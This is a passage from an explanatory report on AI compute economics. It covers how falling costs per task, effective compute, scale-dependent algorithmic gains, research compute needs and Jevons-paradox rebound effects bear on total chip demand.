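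Other companies are short of chips too. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. Companies that can buy hardware are doing so. In *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 103% more on AI infrastructure in 2026 than in 2025.

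Suppose a company wants the output of 50,000 chips but can get only 10,000. If software doubles the output per chip, the company needs 25,000, and its shortfall drops from 40,000 to 15,000. It still buys all 10,000 chips it can get, so the software has replaced only chips that the company wanted and couldn't have.

The target doesn't stay at 50,000 either. According to 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, a Chinese review of M4, MiniMax used a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training, and it plans to raise that ratio to half. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model learns from trial and error. In 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), Yan describes efficiency as a precondition for continuing to build more capable models, not just a way to save money.

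### More memory and extra processors in new devices

Running AI on phones and PCs can also lead manufacturers to put more hardware in them. According to *BaseRT* (2026), recent PC chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD include NPUs, and Qualcomm promotes one of its chips for language models with more than 13 billion weights. At 4.5 bits per weight, such a model takes up at least 7.3 GB of memory. *EnerInfer* (2026) notes that most commercial systems for running language models on devices rely on NPUs.

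Memory is the bigger constraint. On the iPhone 16 Pro's 8 GB, Qwen3-4B scored 6.5 points lower than on the Apple desktop at the same 4-bit precision, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues put down partly to the lack of memory. They also found that the memory available to AI on consumer hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, and they call this the main reason larger models can now run locally. (They warn that rising memory prices could slow the trend.)

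Some ways of saving arithmetic need more memory. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, but the device has to keep all of them in memory, as *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, the best local model in *Intelligence per Watt*, uses no more than 20 billion weights for each token but has to store about 120 billion.

People may have bought much of this memory anyway, for video editing or games, but some are buying machines to run AI locally. Saad-Falcon and Narayan report that Apple's Mac Mini became a favourite among developers for running models, and that Nvidia now sells a desktop computer, the DGX Spark, with 128 GB of memory.

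Personal devices also can't share memory the way users of a data centre do, because each device needs its own copy of the model. Suppose a million people use the 8-billion-weight model, and 1% of them are using it at any moment. If each H100 serves 300 users at once, with 1,000 tokens of text each, the data centre needs 34 chips, with 2,720 GB of memory in total. A million copies on personal devices, at 4.5 bits per weight, take up 4.5 million GB. The devices may already have had most of that memory, but if manufacturers add 1 GB per device for AI, the added memory is still more than 360 times what the data centre needs.

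## How fast is the compute behind a fixed level of performance falling?

The price of reaching a given test score with a language model has recently fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold a year. The compute required has fallen less, because the price also depends on chip costs and sellers' profit margins. After allowing for both, the best estimate is a threefold fall in compute a year, and better frameworks and kernels explain only part of that. Meanwhile, running the most capable model available has become more expensive.

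For most of these estimates, researchers pick a benchmark score and track the cheapest way to reach it. Suppose the cheapest model that scores 75% costs $1 per test, and a year later a different model reaches 75% for 20 cents. The price at that score has fallen fivefold, even if neither model's price changed.

### Counting operations

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years. It halved every 16 months, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. They calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them, and stopped counting when a model's top five guesses included the right answer for 79.1% of the test images. At the original pace of Moore's law, chips would have improved about 11-fold over the same period. The operations needed to run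 a classifier of AlexNet's accuracy fell at a similar rate to training compute, 18-fold in five years.

Other tasks improved faster. Training a translation model to a fixed quality took 61 times fewer operations after three years. The measured gain also depends on the starting point. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there.

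Counting operations leaves out chip prices and profit margins. It also leaves out most of what an inference framework does. Hernandez and Brown note that their figure excludes gains from lower-precision numbers, better kernels and higher utilisation.

*The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to train more recent models to a fixed level of performance. For inference, researchers mostly estimate the fall from prices, because AI companies rarely publish how many operations their models need to answer a question.

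### Prices at a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions; a mock AIME mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, which has real programming problems. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models.

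The cost of running a whole test is a better measure than the price per token, because newer models often write much more before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves.

For each test, they fitted this equation:

log(price of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years

logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

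With the logit, gains near the top of the scale count for more, so going from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The number c is the yearly change in the log of the price at an unchanged score, so a c of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would never choose it.

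Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with only open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so a company that hosts one can't charge much more than the cost of the hardware without losing customers to a competitor. The researchers then divided the result by 1.43, assuming that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year. They count the remainder as algorithmic progress.

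The table shows how many times cheaper each test became per year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Maths (mock AIME) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too little data | too little data |

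In maths, the price fell 2.5 times faster for all models than for open-weight models alone, which suggests that closed-model companies were cutting their margins. In science, the two rates were close. The programming result comes from only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

The threefold figure is less solid than the close agreement between science and maths suggests. It depends on leaving out the models that were poor value. With every open-weight model included, the price of the science test fell only 1.2 times a year, less than cheaper chips alone should have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers may have designed those models for other things, such as speed. (The chip adjustment is also slightly uncertain. The title of the Epoch AI analysis behind it refers to a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which would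 mean dividing by 1.3 and would raise the algorithmic figure to about 3.6.)

Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of a threefold yearly improvement with the 3.1-fold gain from better models in *Intelligence per Watt*. The comparison gives their estimate little support, because the 3.1-fold gain took two years, or about 1.8 times a year, and was a rise in accuracy rather than a fall in the compute needed for a fixed accuracy.

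The price fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. In the highest band of science scores, it fell by a factor of 31 a year, and in the lowest by only 1.7. Cheaper chips alone would lower it by a factor of 1.43 a year, so software progress added little in the lowest band. High scores may have become cheaper faster because developers made more use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs.

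### Why Epoch AI finds a faster fall

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The report covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which a version of OpenAI's o3 could reach for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach it for 0.04 cents a question.

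That example works out to a fall by a factor of more than 80 a year, far above the average. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of about 75 a year just after a model first reaches it, and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a level of performance nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, some of the early fall comes from lower profits rather than savings in compute.

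Epoch AI's factor of 13 is comparable to Gundlach and colleagues' range of 5 to 10, before either is adjusted for cheaper chips or falling margins. Dividing 13 by the same 1.43 for cheaper chips leaves about 9, which still includes the effect of falling margins.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the datasets cover different periods. Epoch AI's data start a year earlier than Gundlach and colleagues' and continue into 2026. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Gundlach and colleagues' data end before that drop.

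The measured rate also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found 16- to 19-fold annual falls in maths and 7- to 10-fold annual falls in games, and Gundlach and colleagues also found a faster fall in maths than in science. A study with more maths tests, or more scores that models have only just reached, will report a faster average fall.

The two studies also differ in the options they assume buyers have. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the thirteenfold estimate compares reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. The cheapest way to get a mediocre score might be to run a strong new model with little reasoning, and a study that tests each model at one setting would miss that option.

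Earlier estimates were even higher. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price per token for a fixed level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Price per token does not account for the growing length of answers.

All of these rates describe the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu built a price index for the whole market, using 21,024 list prices and a single capability scale that combines many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. It fell in steps as new models arrived, and did not fall from January to July 2026. The index doesn't contradict the faster estimates, because it also covers expensive models. A customer gets the 13-fold saving only by switching to the newest cheapest model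 each time, which takes work if a product has been built and tested around one model.

Zhu also looked at the price per completed task and couldn't establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's result, as Zhu acknowledges. The token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, applied to all earlier months, and the data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest options.

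### Energy per Gemini prompt

Google can measure the energy its own machines use, so its figures don't depend on prices. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. The 0.24 watt-hours includes processors, memory, idle spare machines and cooling, but not training.

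Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better utilisation. Multiplying these gives 32, so rounding could account for the rest. Carbon emissions per prompt fell further, by a factor of 44, partly because Google's electricity became cleaner, which doesn't save any computing.

Emissions from making the machines, a better guide to hardware use, fell 36-fold per prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. If they are right, the median prompt needed a small fraction of the machine time it had needed a year earlier.

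But the result depends heavily on how Google defines the median. It calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose a large model uses 8 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.25. If 60% of prompts go to the large model, the median is 8 watt-hours. If the app then moves some users to the small model, so that it serves 60% of prompts, the median drops to 0.25, a 32-fold fall, although neither model has become more efficient. The average across all prompts, which determines the total electricity bill, falls only from 4.9 to 3.4 watt-hours.

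Google hasn't published the shares, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from such a switch. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts on underused models, can distort the average. The median is a sensible measure of a typical user's prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts won't give Google's total energy use.

Google also didn't hold performance constant. Its *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* says the company's responses improved over the year. If so, the fall at constant quality would have been larger, but Google gives no test scores to calculate it. It didn't hold the questions constant either, and people may have asked for different things in 2025.

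### How much comes from frameworks and kernels

Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithmic" for every technical gain that doesn't come from hardware. That includes better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and faster serving software, which lets companies that host open-weight models charge less.

The gains on unchanged chips in MLPerf and InferenceX ranged from nothing to a little under threefold within a few months. If serving software cut costs by a factor of 1.5 in a typical year, better models would account for the remaining factor of about 2.1 in the 3.2-fold fall. The 1.5 is only an illustration, and no study has separated the effects of serving software and better models.

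List prices are weak evidence that better frameworks and cheaper chips don't produce most of the savings. Zhu found that the price of a model that stayed on sale fell only about 7% a year. Both frameworks and chips make existing models cheaper to run, so if they were producing most of the savings and sellers passed them on, these prices should have fallen much faster. But sellers may have kept the savings as profit. New models also launch on the latest software, so some of the benefit could be in their launch prices.

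Google's breakdown doesn't settle the question either. Elsworth and colleagues list many reasons for the improvement, including Google's compiler and kernels, speculative decoding, quantisation and distillation, but they don't say how much each contributed. The factor of 1.4 for utilisation is the only software gain they separate from changes to the model. The factor of 23 could include some work on kernels, but a large part probably came from using smaller models and running fewer weights per token.

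Changes to the models clearly account for most of the efficiency gain in training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gain for language models between 2017 and 2023, measured on a log scale, to two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The same changes would save a small developer less, because the gain also depends on scale.

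A company that moved last year's model to this year's framework would get only a fraction of the yearly fall in price, and would have to replace the model to get the rest.

### The best models cost more to run

The price of any given score fell, but the cost of getting the highest available score rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three tests, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The best models are larger and write much more before they answer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in late 2024.

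Both trends can hold at once. If a test at today's record score costs $100 to run, the same score should cost $10 to $20 in a year. But by then a newer model will hold the record, and running the test on it will cost $300 to $1,800.

To see how much progress came with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues measured the yearly rise in scores twice, once ignoring the cost of running the test and once holding it constant. Among models that offered the best value at some point, the logit of the science test score rose by 1.30 a year when they ignored cost and by 0.68 when they held it constant. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise in a year to about 79% if spending could grow and to about 66% if it couldn't. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending.

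The same comparison gives much smaller shares for the other two tests, about 15% in maths and 19% in programming. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of running the model. In maths, a model costing $0.10 could match the performance of a $1.00 model from about three months earlier.

The science result also depends on which models one includes. Among the seven models that held the record at some point, progress was the same with and without the adjustment for cost. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and spending, especially since spending rose over time.

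Epoch AI argues that high running costs may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. That is true for someone with a fixed task, such as sorting customer emails, who can wait a year and pay a fraction of the price. But a software company that switches to the best coding model every few months may never see its bill fall.

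## Can better software stand in for more compute in building stronger models?

Better software can replace chips for a developer that wants to match an existing model. It works less well for a developer that wants the strongest model, because a rival with the same software and more chips will build a stronger one. Some of the largest efficiency gains seem to appear only in large training runs, and developers need chips to run the experiments that find new gains. Most of the evidence concerns algorithmic efficiency rather than faster code.

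### Counting efficiency as extra chips

Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so better methods count like extra chips. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations. If it triples its chips, it can do 3 × 10^24 operations in the same time. If it finds methods that need a third of the operations for the same result, its effective compute also rises to 3 × 10^24, and forecasters expect a model as capable as the one trained on three times the chips. Doing both raises effective compute to 9 × 10^24.

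Chips and software efficiency are interchangeable in this way only if a method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Epoch AI pictures this as a graph of capability against training compute, on which better software shifts the whole line left without changing its slope. A method that saves two-thirds of the compute in a small test would then save two-thirds in the largest training run too.

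Epoch AI's best guess is that better software reduces the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. At the tenfold rate, a developer that bought no more chips would have a thousand times as much effective compute after three years.

Effective compute is a misleading measure of progress from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate and took 3% as much compute to train, which counts as a gain of about 33-fold. But that figure leaves out the compute needed to train the larger model first. As Epoch AI points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let the developer reach higher ones with its full compute budget.

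### Why the leader keeps its chips busy

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of efficiency gains. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level without spending more (the performance effect).

A scaling curve shows both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses one from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models, which can be rearranged as:

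loss = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10^19 ÷ effective compute)^(1 ÷ 6.5)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. No model can get below 1.69 on this curve, because text is never fully predictable. The table shows the formula's results for two developers before and after a threefold gain in efficiency.

| Developer | Operations available | Loss before | Loss after | Operations now needed for the old loss |
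|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^23 | 2.004 | 1.955 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Large | 10^25 | 1.845 | 1.821 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The large developer could now switch off two-thirds of its chips and train a model as good as its last one. But a rival with half the large developer's original budget, 5 × 10^24 operations, could use the same methods to reach a loss of 1.835 and train a better model. A developer that wants the strongest model therefore keeps all its chips running.

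Doubling the compute removes about 10% of the avoidable loss (the part above 1.69) both before and after the efficiency gain, so the curve doesn't show that developers will buy more compute. Whether they do depends on what a better model is worth. Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress and spending argues that they will.

The small developer gains too, but it doesn't catch up. If methods became three times as efficient every year and both developers' budgets stayed the same, the small developer would match the large one's original model after a little over four years. By then the large developer would have made the same improvements and would still have a hundred times as much effective compute. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep discovering new capabilities first while older ones spread. For example, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later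 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

Companies don't all get software improvements at the same time. Leading companies keep some methods secret and have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap between them. Publishing a model's weights narrows it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying ideas is unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that knew how to reproduce a new model on the day of its release might need three months for the training run, during which the leader would move further ahead.

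More efficient software replaces extra compute when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leading developer has almost nothing to gain from more compute, and smaller developers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect the opposite where models compete directly, as in financial trading, because even a small lead can be worth a great deal.

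### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested whether a method saves the same share of compute at every scale. The researchers started with a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model encodes word order. They measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

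Most changes saved less than half the compute. The individual gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the changes achieved only 7.9-fold when combined. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

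To look for it, the researchers trained models of many sizes, up to 29 million weights. They compared the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, with a modern transformer and a "retro" one built from older components. For each design they fitted a curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid on the text used, and A and α are numbers estimated from the results. A larger α means extra compute helps more.

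| Design | α | Avoidable loss removed by ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |

The transformer gains more than the LSTM from each increase in compute, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reduce the avoidable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. The two transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the newer components save a similar share of compute in small and large runs.

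The better balance between model size and training text also saves more in larger runs. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times more compute would make its model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times more text. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a saving of almost nothing at 10^19 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. A university group limited to 10^19 operations could follow the new rule perfectly and save nothing. (The calculation assumes that developers had been following the old rule, which is unclear for many models.)

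At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's figure for a typical notable model in 2023, switching from the LSTM to a transformer gives a 352-fold gain. This multiplies with the 3.7-fold gain from the better balance and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two factors make up the 88% of log-scale gains mentioned earlier. At 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20-fold. Moore's law would have given 32-fold over ten years, so better chips may have helped more than better algorithms for people training very small models.

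These results undermine calculating effective compute by simple multiplication. With the fitted values of α, tripling a transformer's training compute also raises its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM by a factor of about 1.5, even with no new discovery. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. The paper describes a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers whose efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but, on the paper's assumptions, stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

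### How far the result can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating".

The total is therefore very uncertain. If the difference in α between the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger, with the fitted loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the gain across that range. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the difference in α, since researchers have spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers.

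Some of the missing gain may have come from better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained all its models on the same collection of web text, so its experiments couldn't detect this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations per model. On ten fairly easy tests, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold product of the two separate gains.

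Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well, so better data may save less compute at that scale. They also think that work on model design was valuable mainly because it made more compute usable. As training runs grow, calculations become unstable and chips run out of memory. Software that fixes these problems lets a developer use more chips to train one model, which makes additional hardware more useful.

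Scale could matter even more than *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. The paper counts mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another of 20-fold at 10^20. In both estimates, the gain grows with compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the first paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, compared with every 7 months as they grew.

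Reinforcement learning may depend on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reward it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because the underlying models had become good enough. Researchers have measured how the saving changes with compute for earlier stages of training, but nobody has done so for reinforcement learning.

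The best evidence on the other side comes from Epoch AI, which noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale do. If so, developers can make at least some progress without larger training runs.

### Finding efficiencies takes chips

A developer also needs compute to discover better methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that such runs also took a minority of this spending at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their figures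 when they went public. Much of the remaining compute goes to experiments at various scales.

Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final training runs, but Z.ai didn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Small experiments take little compute, but their results don't always carry over to large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas can help more at large scale, such as the transformer, whose advantage is modest in small runs. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and test.

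Greater efficiency should also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could let progress keep accelerating on the same hardware. Whether it does depends on which experiments researchers need. Suppose a company has 9 × 10^24 operations for research and uses another 10^24 for its final training run. It can run nine full-size trials. If its methods become three times as efficient, it can run 27 trials of models as good as its old one. But if it uses the gain to train a stronger model with the same 10^24 operations, each full-size trial of the new model also takes 10^24, so it can still run only nine.

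### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

If researchers can get the same results from fewer experiments by planning them better, labour can replace some compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which companies increase compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research.

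Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace compute, using staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research compute in operations, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour could easily replace compute. The elasticity was −0.10 when they measured compute in full-size experiments. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

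The results differ because operations became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. If the price per operation halves and the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Measured in operations, they bought more compute as its price fell, which would be expected if compute could replace labour. But the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, so the same growth in spending would also be expected if companies couldn't do without those experiments.

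The data can't show which measure is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong. The estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's compute went to final runs implies that research used nine times as much compute as training, not a third as much, although the two sources may classify training runs differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls their findings inconclusive.

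Labour can still speed up research considerably if the two inputs are only mild complements. One common formula, with equal weights for compute and labour, is:

research output = (½ × compute^(−0.2) + ½ × labour^(−0.2))^(−5)

In a formula where the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is about 0.83, output rises from 1 towards 32 if compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 towards infinity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold at this elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same kind of formula gives only a doubling. How far better software can stand in for compute therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which researchers can barely estimate.

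Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, and gave compute about two-thirds of the weight. Under those assumptions, increasing labour alone contributes only about a third as much as increasing both. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much compute matters.

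### Automated researchers on a fixed number of chips

The most ambitious case for software replacing hardware is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips or human staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this requires two kinds of progress. AI has to take over more research tasks, or the remaining human work will limit the pace of research. It also has to use less compute per task, or the same chips will have to cover more and more work.

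Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. At those rates, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the acceleration. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it tests whether AI can replace human researchers but not whether research can replace that compute.

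Cunningham and colleagues are more sceptical that progress can accelerate by itself at present. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress could accelerate by itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its models made them about four times as productive, and those models scored roughly 16 points higher than the company's early-2025 model. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. They also expect the effect per point to grow as models improve.

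Even a real acceleration could soon stall. Suppose training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI researchers improve one until it needs almost no compute. Total compute falls by almost half, but it can't fall much further until somebody improves the other step.

Past rates of progress may not be a good guide, either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so researchers may be crediting software with gains that more chips made possible. It also lists ways around a shortage of compute, including better predictions from small experiments and research that needs no experiments. Epoch AI thinks the shortage would probably prevent an intelligence explosion but doesn't rule one out.

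Automated researchers also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If the number of chips is fixed, each additional automated researcher leaves less compute for training and experiments.

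## What decides whether a saving per task lowers total compute?

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025. The company lost $593 billion in value, a one-day record for any company, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025). Investors were reacting to R1, a model DeepSeek had built on its V3 model. *Is Nvidia still unstoppable* (Gülen, 2025) puts the reported cost at $6 million and the time at two months. The $6 million covered only V3's final training run, but V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with far less compute.

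Part of DeepSeek's saving came from better software. According to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, DeepSeek split work among its chips more efficiently than its competitors did and began each step before the previous one had finished, which kept the chips busy. Many investors concluded that AI companies would buy fewer chips.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella drew the opposite conclusion the same day. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". The Jevons paradox occurs when using something more efficiently encourages so much extra use that total consumption rises. Bank of America analysts also invoked it that week, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an economist who used it to explain why AI costs would keep rising even though the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023.

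Nvidia's share price is poor evidence for either side because it reflects the profits investors expect, which new competition can reduce even if chip sales rise. Epoch AI considered DeepSeek's saving less unusual than the market did. It estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance was already falling about threefold a year, so a tenfold saving was roughly two years of normal progress. Both sides accepted that each task would need less compute but disagreed about how much more AI people would use.

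### How much use has to grow

The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that compute is the only cost of a task and that sellers pass on any saving in full. If better software divides the compute per task by g, the price also falls by a factor of g:

tasks change by a factor of g^ε

total compute changes by a factor of g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

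The table shows the effect of a tenfold saving.

| Elasticity | Tasks afterwards | Total compute afterwards | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | the same | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much | 340% |

If use didn't change, a tenfold saving per task would cut total compute by 90%. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would cut total compute by 68%, because extra use would cancel out 22 of the 90 percentage points, a rebound of about 24%. A rebound above 100% is called a Jevons paradox, and under these assumptions it requires an elasticity above 1.

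In the first section's example, a service's software became four times as efficient and requests to the service grew tenfold. If the lower price caused all that growth, the elasticity was about 1.7. If requests would have grown tenfold anyway, the elasticity was zero, and the service needed fewer chips than it would have with the old software.

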